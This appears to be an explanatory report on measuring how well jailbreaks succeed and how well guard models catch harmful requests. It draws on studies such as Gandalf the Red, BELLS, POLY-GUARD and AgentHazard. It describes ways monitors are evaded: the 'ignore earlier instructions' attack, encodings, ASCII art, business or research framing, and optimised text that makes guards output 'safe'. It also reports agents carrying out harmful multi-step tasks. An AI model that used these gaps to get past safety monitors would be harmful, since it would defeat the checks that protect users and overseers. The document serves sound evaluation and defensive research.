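A change in the mix of attackers can be hard to see. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied a public game from the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. In October and November 2024 they ran a version that randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three setups, and they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The model was an open-ended chatbot in the first setup, summarised the player's text in the second, and was supposed to talk only about wizards in the third.

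Players worked through six levels. The first had no defence, and the second had a weak system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The next three came in random order. One added a filter that blocked messages containing certain words, one added a second call to the model to review the exchange, and one had a long, strict system prompt. The last level combined all three defences. A session is one player's attempts at one level, and the table shows the share of sessions in the summarising setup in which the player failed to get the password.

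| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| Weak prompt | 68% | 81% | 53% |
| Weak prompt and word filter | 64% | 55% | 57% |
| Weak prompt and review by a model | 43% | 88% | 82% |
| Strong prompt | 80% | 92% | 99% |
| Strong prompt, word filter and review | 58% | 83% | 75% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that adding defences can weaken a system. On GPT-4, the strong prompt alone stopped players in 99% of sessions, but with two further checks it stopped them in only 75%. On GPT-4o-mini, adding a word filter to the weak prompt apparently cut players' failure rate from 81% to 55%.

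The likely reason is that the group of players changed from level to level. Only players who had beaten the weak prompt went on to the middle levels, and only those who had beaten all three middle levels reached the last one. By then they were also well practised. Few players got that far, so the figures in the bottom row are also rough. Pfister and colleagues still regard the last level as the hardest. A company will get the same distortion if it invites only its best testers to attack its newest monitor.

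### Adjusting for what the players chose

Pfister and colleagues randomised the models and the setups, but the players chose their own attacks. The game gave hints about the defence, so players had good reason to choose differently at each level. A player who knows that a filter looks for the password in the answer might ask the model to spell the password backwards. Players therefore often use simple attacks where those work and elaborate ones where nothing works well. A raw success rate for each type of attack would mix the strength of the attack with the strength of the defences it faced.

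An invented example shows how far off the raw rates could be. Suppose players use two types of attack 1,000 times each, at an easy level and a hard one.

| Attack | Successes at easy level | Successes at hard level | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 810 of 900 (90%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 81.5% | 47.5% |
| Encoded question | 95 of 100 (95%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 27.5% | 57.5% |

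The encoded question works better at both levels but has a far lower raw rate. The adjusted rate weights the levels the same way for both attacks. Half of all attempts were at each level, so the adjusted rate is $(90\% + 5\%)/2$ for the direct question and $(95\% + 20\%)/2$ for the encoded one.

The interventional success rate in the Gandalf study works the same way. If $a$ is a type of attack, $s$ a setup and $d$ a combination of model and level, it is

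$$\sum_d P(\text{success} \mid a, d, s)\,P(d \mid s).$$

This estimates what would happen in an experiment that randomly assigned players to a combination of model and level and made them use attack $a$. Pfister and colleagues sorted the attacks into nine overlapping categories with a classifier that they trained on 100 to 200 hand-labelled prompts per category.

The paper doesn't print a raw ranking next to the adjusted one, so readers can't tell which attacks moved up or down. The adjusted rates differ by setup. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded about 50% of the time in the summarising setup and about 20% in the open chatbot. (The paper prints these two figures in the opposite order, but its text describes the attack as more successful in the summarising setup.) A summarising model treats the player's message as material to work on, so an attacker has to get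 it to read the message as an instruction, which a chatbot already does. In the chatbot setup, asking for hints, asking indirectly and asking for a poem or story about the password were among the best attacks. Coded messages did badly in the wizard setup, probably because the model didn't recognise that they were about wizards.

The adjustment accounts for the model and the level but not for the player's skill, so an attack that good players prefer will still look stronger than it is. It also uses only the last prompt of each session, so a success after thirty failures counts the same as a success on the first try. Against the strong prompt on GPT-3.5, successful players in the open chatbot needed 28 prompts on average, compared with 1.4 when there was no defence. The adjusted rate is also an average over defences, whereas an attacker who targets one product faces only that product's defence.

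Another way to equalise the mix is to replay the same attacks against every defence. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompts from the middle levels, dropped those that the weak prompt alone could stop, and sent the rest to all three middle defences. Only 14.5% of these prompts failed against all three, so the defences were catching different attacks. However, players had written each prompt for one particular defence and would have written different prompts for the other two.

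The false alarm rate likewise depends on the mix of harmless requests. With the strong prompt, GPT-4o-mini refused 0.1% of 1,000 ordinary requests and 11.9% of 60 harmless requests that the team wrote to look suspicious, such as a question about how to protect a password.

### One try against the best of 392

Even when two tests use the same prompts, their success rates may measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a published attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as a success, the attackers' goals, and the conditions they work under, including how many tries they get. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each published rate measures its probability accurately (measurement validity).

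Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. An established method called GCG had a success rate of 31%, and the team's own method had a success rate of 89%. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a prompt. Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of this search for each prompt, then generated one answer with the final string. Their own method left the prompt unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It generated eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 for the final judgement.

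A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one treatment by how many patients survive two years and another by how many survive three. They suggest that a fairer test would have used the best of 392 strings from GCG's own search.

They then repeated the experiment with the same 100 harmful prompts, drawing 49 answers per prompt at each setting. Near 20% of individual answers succeeded at almost every setting, and the share rose only at the most random ones. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as the settings became more random. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable, but most of the effect they reported came from counting the best of many tries.

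The best-of-49 rate could rise while the one-try rate stayed the same because, at the more random settings, many prompts succeeded less often but more prompts had at least a small chance of success. The invented figures below show how much this can matter.

| Chances of success for 100 prompts | One try | Best of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| 15 always succeed, 50 succeed one time in ten, 35 never do | 20% | 65% |
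| All succeed one time in five | 20% | Almost 100% |

A monitor's miss rate also doesn't show how much an attacker gains by retrying. A developer can measure this by running each request several times and recording the results for each request. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same text, the request needs small changes between runs. Chouldechova and colleagues note that later researchers often cannot correct a misleading comparison because nobody kept records that detailed.

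Counting a jailbreak as successful if any of many tries works can also make it look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per goal but tried the undisguised prompts only once each, and 31% of those succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same undisguised prompts 50 times each, at a setting that made its outputs very random, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. *Position* (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of safety evaluations, also lists mixing single-try and many-try attacks among the field's common faults.

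### Judges that err more in some slices

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. They usually leave this to a judge, which may be a language model, a small classifier or a simple search for phrases such as "I cannot". Suppose the judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

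$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge counts a share $t$ = 90% of real successes and a share $f$ = 30% of failures as successes on the first system, while on the second $t$ = 76% and $f$ = 16%. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to recover the true rate. A developer who has checked a sample of answers by hand for each system can correct the error by computing $(\text{measured rate} - f)/(t - f)$, which gives 50% in both cases.

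Real judges disagree enough to change which model looks more vulnerable. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Jailbreaks that add strings of nonsense may also have inflated success rates, since they can confuse a model into giving a useless answer that the judge mistakes for a harmful one. Such errors also affect the results that companies get from automated red-teaming tools. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines how unstable the judges in these tools are.

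The Gandalf game largely avoids the problem, because a player either enters the right password or doesn't. Few harms are so easy to verify.

Judge error can also make a single monitor's catch rate differ between slices of the data. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones in both English and a rare language, with 500 cases of each kind per language. The judge correctly labels 95% of the harmful cases in both languages, but it wrongly labels 1% of the harmless cases as harmful in English and 10% in the rare language. If the judge's and monitor's errors are independent, the measured catch rate is 89% in English and 82% in the rare language. The monitor is equally good in both languages, but the rare-language rate is lower because more harmless cases that the monitor correctly left unflagged are counted as misses.

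The opposite error is more dangerous. If the judge and the monitor miss the same harmful cases, those cases are not counted and the measured catch rate is too high. This is most likely when both use the same underlying model. Pfister and colleagues saw a related effect in the level where the model reviewed its own exchanges. The defence was weaker than they had expected, and they think this was partly because the same tricks fooled the model in both roles.

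The prompts themselves may be mislabeled. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities in the set that Chu and colleagues used, which were supposed to lead to violations of OpenAI's rules. They judged that complying would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two. A high success rate in that category is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking whether each prompt asks for something harmful, and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and type of attack. For a monitor, that means hand-checking a sample from every subset whose rate the developer intends to publish.

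### When the pooled figure is the right one

A pooled rate is a fair basis for choosing between two monitors if both have faced the same cases and those cases resemble what the chosen monitor will face. It also suits questions about volume, such as how many harmful requests got through last month or how many flagged requests human reviewers will have to read, but then the mix of cases should come from real traffic. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about comparing categories of harm. Success rates for adult content and for crime are hard to compare when one set of prompts is more difficult, but if both sets reflect what users actually send, the difference shows which kind of misbehaviour is more frequent in practice.

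When the mix has changed over time, the choice between pooled and separate rates depends on why it changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with the contraceptive pill, which can promote blood clots through its effect on the blood but also prevents pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Researchers who want the pill's total effect on clots should not analyse pregnant and non-pregnant women separately, because that would leave out the clots the pill prevents by preventing pregnancy. But if a factor such as age or sex influences both who gets a treatment and how well they do, researchers should split the data by it. The numbers can look identical in the two cases, so researchers need to know the causes to decide whether to pool the rates.

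If the traffic changed for reasons unrelated to the monitor, for instance because a new disguise spread on a web forum, the developer should compare A and B on each type of attack separately. But if attackers turned to disguises because A blocked their direct requests, A caused the change in mix, and the fall from 82% to 67% is a real result of the switch. The switch could still have been right, because A may also have driven some attackers away. If harmful requests fell from 1,000 to 400, A now misses 132 of them, whereas B used to miss 180.

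The developer can separate the two effects by running B silently on a labelled sample of the new traffic. In the example, A catches 67% of the requests, and B would catch 58% of the same requests.

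## Guard models compared by attack type and harm category

Several teams have run the same prompts through many guard models at once, so a difference in the test mix cannot explain why one model beats another. They report results by harm category, such as fraud or weapons, and by attack type, such as a plain request or one hidden in an encoding. An attacker usually has a free choice only of the attack type. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon gains nothing from a monitor's weakness on fraud, but he can try any disguise. If $c_{h,a}$ is the catch rate for harm category $h$ and attack type $a$, the lowest rate he can find for his own category is

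$$\min_a c_{h,a}.$$

A guard model's gap in one harm category helps only the people who want that kind of help, but anyone seeking harmful help may be able to exploit a gap for one attack type.

### Plain and disguised requests

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested monitors on BELLS, a set of test prompts from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. It has 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 harm categories, plus 330 harmless and 330 borderline ones. The team also made more than 5,000 disguised versions using three families of jailbreak. Syntactic jailbreaks alter the request's characters, narrative ones wrap it in a story or role, and generative ones use a language model to rewrite it repeatedly.

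In January and February 2025, the team tested five specialised monitors and six general-purpose language models. The general-purpose models got only a short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The table shows all five specialised monitors and two of the general-purpose models. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Monitor | Disguised requests caught | Plain requests caught | Plain CBRN requests caught | Plain expert-advice requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
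|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 100% | 30.0% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 100% | 20.0% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 100% | 26.7% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 63.3% | 43.3% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

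(The paper's own table appears to have the headings of the first two columns swapped, because the plain-request rates by harm category average out to roughly the figures under "adversarial".)

LLM Guard caught four in five disguised harmful requests and almost no plain ones. A companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that specialised monitors had learned to recognise familiar jailbreak templates, and flagged them even when the question inside was how to make hot chocolate. Missing plain requests matters less if the model behind the monitor reliably refuses them, and LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in detecting jailbreaks. The team replies that a deployed misuse filter has to handle every kind of threat.

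No monitor caught more than 80% of requests in every harm category, mainly because the best rate for expert advice was 46.7%. All six general models caught every CBRN request. Ranking monitors by their worst harm category would put Lakera Guard, at 43.3%, above GPT-4, at 30.0%, although GPT-4 did better in nine of the eleven categories. This ranking depends heavily on the expert-advice category, where people probably disagree more about which requests are harmful than they do about requests for nerve agents.

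### What the BELLS score hides

The score combines the catch rate on disguised requests $D$, the catch rate on plain requests $P$ and the false positive rate on plain harmless requests $F$:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}D + \tfrac{1}{4}P + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - F).$$

A monitor that flags nothing scores 0.5, as does one that flags everything, so LLM Guard's 0.700 is a modest result. The team gave false alarms half of the total weight to lower the scores of monitors that flag everything, which would be about two thirds if the three rates counted equally. A monitor that caught half of the plain harmful requests and half of the disguised ones, and flagged 10% of harmless requests, would also score 0.70, but without a gap as large as LLM Guard's.

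The score doesn't count false alarms on disguised harmless requests. Mariaccia and colleagues reasonably omitted these cases because a jailbreak wrapper makes even a harmless request ambiguous. But a filter that flagged every jailbreak template and nothing else would score 0.75, higher than three of the five specialised monitors.

The disguised catch rate $D$ is a weighted average, with weights of 0.699 for narrative jailbreaks, 0.192 for syntactic ones and 0.110 for generative ones. These weights are a compromise between equal shares and shares proportional to each family's number of harmful prompts (3,557, 548 and 60). A monitor that missed every syntactic jailbreak would lose at most 0.048 of its total score. LLM Guard caught none of the requests in two common encodings, and its $D$ of 79.9% is close to the 81% that a monitor would get by catching everything except the syntactic family.

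### Newer monitors on a larger test

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems on new prompts and partly reversed the earlier conclusion. Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of 1,100 plain harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Qwen3Guard also caught at least 85% in each of 11 harm categories. However, those categories no longer included expert advice and government decisions, two of the hardest in 2025, and the test left out borderline requests.

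The new test also measured false positives on harmless requests written in jailbreak form. Lakera Guard had the highest catch rate on jailbreaks, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests, a difference of only about 13 points. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests, a difference of about 75 points. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for the specialised detectors and 14.2% for the general models.

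Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the disguised harmless requests and caught 77.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.6% and 76.6% for Sonnet 4.5. The general models' lead did not extend to prompt injection, where two specialised detectors caught 92.1% and 95.6% of attacks and no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the general models were told to look for harm, and an injected instruction may not look harmful.

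### Public prompts and new ones

Guard models may do well on public prompts because their training data included those prompts or similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

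Accuracy includes harmless prompts that a model correctly lets through. By Young's totals, the public set had 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300, while the new set had only 10 out of 145. A lenient model would therefore be less accurate on the new set even if it caught harmful prompts equally well in both. Readers can work out the catch rates from Young's figures to within a few points. The exact rates depend on how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

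| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Catch rate, public harmful prompts | Catch rate, new harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The change in mix accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall in catch rate, but the drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and large.

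Young suspects that the models had overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them, but acknowledges that the new prompts may be of a different kind. The second explanation fits the other evidence better. In the BELLS-O test, at least 680 of the 1,100 plain harmful requests were newly written or generated. Even if all of Qwen3Guard's misses were among those 680, it caught at least 91% of the new requests. But those requests were openly harmful, whereas Young's new ones mostly posed as ordinary business or research questions. Qwen3Guard probably missed Young's prompts because of their framing rather than their novelty.

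The miss rates by category, with the models' verdicts pooled, show the same pattern.

| Category | Prompts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy edge cases | 10 | 87.8% |
| Business framing | 28 | 87.3% |
| Social engineering | 10 | 82.2% |
| Multi-step scenarios | 10 | 81.1% |
| Research framing | 47 | 73.8% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 401 | 45.9% |
| JailbreakBench, a public test set | 100 | 7.8–24.4%, depending on harm category |

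The new categories are small, and pooling results across models adds verdicts but not prompts, so a miss rate based on ten prompts is only a rough guide. Some labels are also debatable. Young's examples of edge cases include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and one social-engineering prompt is a request for a late refund after a death in the family. It is reasonable for a guard model built to detect dangerous content to let both through. Two annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may have shared a definition of harm that the guard models were never trained to apply.

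Young also found that two of the guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, a fault that catch rates don't measure. One did this in 13.6% of its responses and the other in 11.1%. In one case, a model wrote a fake news article when it should have flagged the request as harmful.

### Subject areas and severity

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, built a much larger test from more than 150 published policies, laws and codes of conduct. It has over 100,000 examples in eight areas, including finance, law and computer code, and pairs each harmful example with a harmless one on the same topic. The team reports each guard model's catch rate and its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a catch rate $c$ and a false positive rate $f$ give

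$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1 + c + f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{2c}{F_1} - 1 - c.$$

The table gives the published catch rates, with the approximate false positive rates that they imply in brackets.

| Guard model | GDPR (EU privacy law) | Law | Computer code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90% (82%) | 64% (3%) | 50% (33%) | 86% (29%) |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 88% (37%) | 74% (11%) | 55% (17%) | 90% (22%) |
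| Llama Guard 2 | 60% (27%) | 87% (92%) | 36% (5%) | 86% (10%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3% (10%) | 66% (67%) | 29% (20%) | 76% (6%) |

Some of the highest catch rates mean little because the model also flags most harmless content. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the harmful legal examples but seems to have flagged 92% of the harmless ones, so its flags didn't help identify harmful content in that category. Catch rates within a category can also change between versions. Llama Guard 4 caught 3% of the privacy violations, down from 60% two versions earlier, even though its average F1 score on social media content was about twice that of the first version. A developer who upgrades a guard model may therefore lose coverage of some harms without seeing a drop in the average score.

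Kang and colleagues then attacked the five most capable guard models, using examples that all five had caught. They added text that an automated search had tuned to make the monitor output "safe". This worked on 19.8% of examples for WildGuard, 64.5% to 77.6% for three others and 92.8% for Granite Guardian 5B. WildGuard may have done better partly because it flags so much, including most harmless privacy examples, which also makes it harder to get a "safe" label for harmful ones.

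The attacks succeeded less often for more severe harms. Among examples based on the EU's AI Act, all five models resisted better on practices that the Act bans outright, such as subliminal manipulation, than on less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. WildGuard's failure rate on the banned practices was close to zero. The team suggests that severe harms have clearer meanings and that developers train more on them. These examples did not cover weapons, but the plain requests in BELLS-O did, and they show a similar pattern. Qwen3Guard caught all 100 CBRN requests but only 85 of 100 hate-speech prompts. LLM Guard caught none of the CBRN requests, however, so the pattern does not hold for every monitor.

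### Harm spread over several steps

An AI agent that can run commands and edit files may do harm through a series of steps that each look routine. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks of this kind, with goals such as stealing data or planting a backdoor. In the coding tool Claude Code, 20.4% to 82.9% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the language model used.

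The team also gave the task descriptions to four guard models, showing more steps each time.

| Guard model | First step only | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The low rates for the first step matter little, because that step is usually harmless on its own and a monitor that flagged it would also flag much ordinary work. The last column is more worrying, because by then the guard models had been given the whole plan. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the limit is the training data, not model size. They give no false positive rate, so it is unclear how much more a lower threshold would have caught,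 or how many more false alarms it would have raised. The guard models read only the instructions, and a monitor that watched the agent's commands might have done better.

Qwen3Guard-8B appears in three of these tests, and its catch rate ranges from 95% to below 1%.

| Test | What the monitor saw | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| BELLS-O | Plain harmful requests | 94.9% |
| Young | Harmful prompts from public collections | 90–91% |
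| Young | New harmful prompts, mostly in professional framing | 29–36% |
| AgentHazard | All steps of a harmful task | 16.2% |
| AgentHazard | First step of a harmful task | 0.9% |

The settings differed somewhat. BELLS-O used a strict mode that also counts "controversial" prompts as harmful. In the looser mode, the 94.9% falls to 82.3%. That 12.6-point drop is small compared with the range in the table.

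### Evidence that filters stop most jailbreaks

The most encouraging results come from *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025. Researchers usually test new jailbreaks on a language model alone, but companies normally add filters. The team applied ten published jailbreak methods to 417 harmful requests, sent the resulting prompts to seven language models, and checked whether six filters would have flagged the prompt or the answer. At least one filter detected nearly every method.

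For four of the methods, the table shows the share of attempts on one target, Llama 3.1 8B, that each filter missed. The last column comes from Xin and colleagues' test on 417 harmless prompts, each matched in topic to a harmful one.

| Filter | TAP | Adaptive | CodeChameleon | ReNeLLM | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 34% | 14% | 76% | 39% | 5% |
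| LlamaGuard | 18% | 1% | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 73% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 22% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt, so its perfect catch rate is not evidence that it can recognize attacks, and any collection of filters that includes it will catch everything. The conclusion holds without PromptGuard, however. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed at most 9% of attempts for any combination of jailbreak and target. The TAP jailbreak succeeded on 98% of requests against the small model Mistral-7B, but o3 missed only 1% of those attempts. Published success rates against unprotected models are therefore a poor guide to how often the same attacks would work on a system with a good filter. The 14% false positive rate was measured on harmless prompts about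 subjects such as the history of bombs, and a filter would flag far fewer everyday requests.

Still, the attackers had designed these methods to fool the language model, and most had made no attempt to hide from a filter. The study shows that a filter like o3 would stop most people who copy a published jailbreak. It does not measure what happens when someone adapts the attack to the filter, as Kang and colleagues did when they got past Granite Guardian 5B 92.8% of the time. (Single cells in the tables also need some caution. For another method, AdvPrompter, OpenAI's service supposedly caught 75% of the prompts but missed 31% of the attempts.)

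### Combining monitors with different gaps

GradSafe missed every CodeChameleon attempt and InjecGuard missed none, which suggests running several filters and blocking whatever any of them flags. The combination misses only the attacks that every filter misses. For any attack type or harm category, it therefore misses no more than the best single filter, and it misses fewer if the other filters catch some of what that one misses. Its false positive rate is at least the highest of the individual filters' rates and at most their sum.

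Of the four methods in the table, LlamaGuard did worst on CodeChameleon, missing 20% of attacks. Adding InjecGuard would eliminate those misses, but TAP would then have the highest miss rate. LlamaGuard missed 18% of TAP attacks and InjecGuard missed 73%, so the pair could miss up to 18%, or 13% if their misses were independent. The pair's false positive rate would be between 6% and 12%. Adding o3 to LlamaGuard instead would keep the miss rate at or below 3% on all four methods, with a false positive rate of 14% to 20%, but o3 alone meets that limit with a false positive rate of 14%. It also took 7.2 seconds per case in the team's test, compared with 0.03 seconds for LlamaGuard. Running all the filters except PromptGuard would flag between 14% and 43% of these harmless prompts.

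A majority vote keeps false alarms down. The BELLS team tried a vote among GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 and raised the catch rate from 90% for the best single model to 94%, with fewer false alarms than two of the three. The test had only 100 prompts, harmless ones included, so the gain amounts to a handful of cases. Voting also has an unwelcome effect on weak slices. If three monitors each catch a share $c$ of a slice and err independently, the majority catches

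$$3c^2 - 2c^3,$$

which is less than $c$ whenever $c$ is below one half.

| Rate for each monitor alone | Blocked if any of three flags | Blocked if at least two flag |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate of 90% in a strong slice | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Catch rate of 10% in a weak slice | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| False positive rate of 5% | 14.3% | 0.7% |

The vote improves the pooled catch rate and the false positive rate but lowers the catch rate on the weakest slice. Blocking whenever any monitor raises a flag improves the catch rate on every slice but nearly triples the false positives. A chain in which the second monitor checks only what the first one flagged has the same drawback as the vote, because the second monitor can't catch attacks that the first one missed.

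It is also too optimistic to assume that guard models miss prompts independently, because they share many of their gaps. Young found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten models got wrong, mostly role-play jailbreaks and research-framed requests. If each model had kept its own miss rate but the misses had been independent, only about 139 of the 935 harmful prompts would have gotten past seven or more models. The 291 may include a few harmless prompts that most models wrongly flagged. Shared training data could explain the overlap, and so could the models' shared reliance on openly harmful wording.

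In BELLS-O, the clearest gap shared by the monitors is ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form a picture of the text. The 19 monitors had a median catch rate of 11.6%, and 17 caught less than half. The two that did better also flagged most harmless requests in ASCII art, so they were probably reacting to the format. No combination of these monitors would separate harmful ASCII art requests from harmless ones.

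A developer could block every request that uses a format such as ASCII art. This would raise the overall false positive rate by at most the format's share of harmless traffic, which is 0.01 percentage points if one harmless request in 10,000 uses it. The guard models missed 87% of Young's harmful prompts with business framing and 74% of those with research framing, but blocking these framings would reject far too many harmless requests, because business and research questions make up a large part of a chatbot's legitimate traffic.

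## Languages: telling a weak monitor from a hard prompt

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews two studies that found safety training protected models less well in low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful prompts into such languages and raised the share that got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that prompts in these languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful answers as prompts in high-resource languages, even when users were not attempting a jailbreak.

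*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reported a smaller gap between languages than earlier work had. Its human annotators found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks. A worse result in Swahili than in English can have several causes. The model may be poorly trained in Swahili, the Swahili prompts may be harder to recognise as harmful, or the translator may have changed what the prompts ask for.

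Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method developed for exams. Their data are refusals by the models themselves, which can differ from a monitor's flags. A monitor can miss a prompt that the model it monitors would refuse, or flag one that the model would answer.

### Ability and difficulty

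If one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one, the percentages don't show who is better. Item response theory gives each student an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$ on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

$$\sigma(\theta - \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the student's ability is one point above the difficulty, and to 95% if it is three points above. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers. If students who do well elsewhere get a question wrong, it gets a high difficulty rating, so a student isn't marked down for facing many such questions.

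Zhang and colleagues treat language models as the students and harmful prompts as the questions, and a safe response counts as a right answer. For model $j$ and prompt $i$ in language $L$, the chance of a safe response is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

The four main quantities are:

- $\theta_j$, the model's general safety robustness;
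- $\beta_i$, the hardness of the prompt in English;
- $\gamma_L$, the difficulty of processing the language, which is the same for every model and prompt;
- $\tau_{iL}$, a gap specific to one prompt in one language.

The term $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts a model's robustness in a particular language, and $\alpha_i$ is larger for prompts that more sharply separate safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are all zero for English.

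If every prompt were one point harder in Thai, the equation could express this as $\gamma = 1$ or as $\tau = 1$ for each prompt. To resolve this, the team chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages, held their $\tau$ values close to zero, and assumed that most other $\tau$ values were small. A similar ambiguity remains between $\gamma$ and $\delta$, because adding the same amount to $\gamma_L$ and to every model's $\delta_{jL}$ changes no prediction. The data alone therefore can't distinguish a hard language from one in which every model is poorly trained.

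### Two languages with the same jailbreak rate

Suppose a hypothetical model has $\theta = 3$ and is tested on ten prompts, each with $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. In English, it gives a harmful answer to each prompt 5% of the time. In language A, the model is less robust, with $\delta = -1$. In language B, it is as robust as in English, but one prompt has a gap of $\tau = 4.2$.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
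|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to each of nine prompts | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Harmful answers to the tenth prompt | 5% | 12% | 77% |
| Jailbreak rate | 5% | 12% | 12% |

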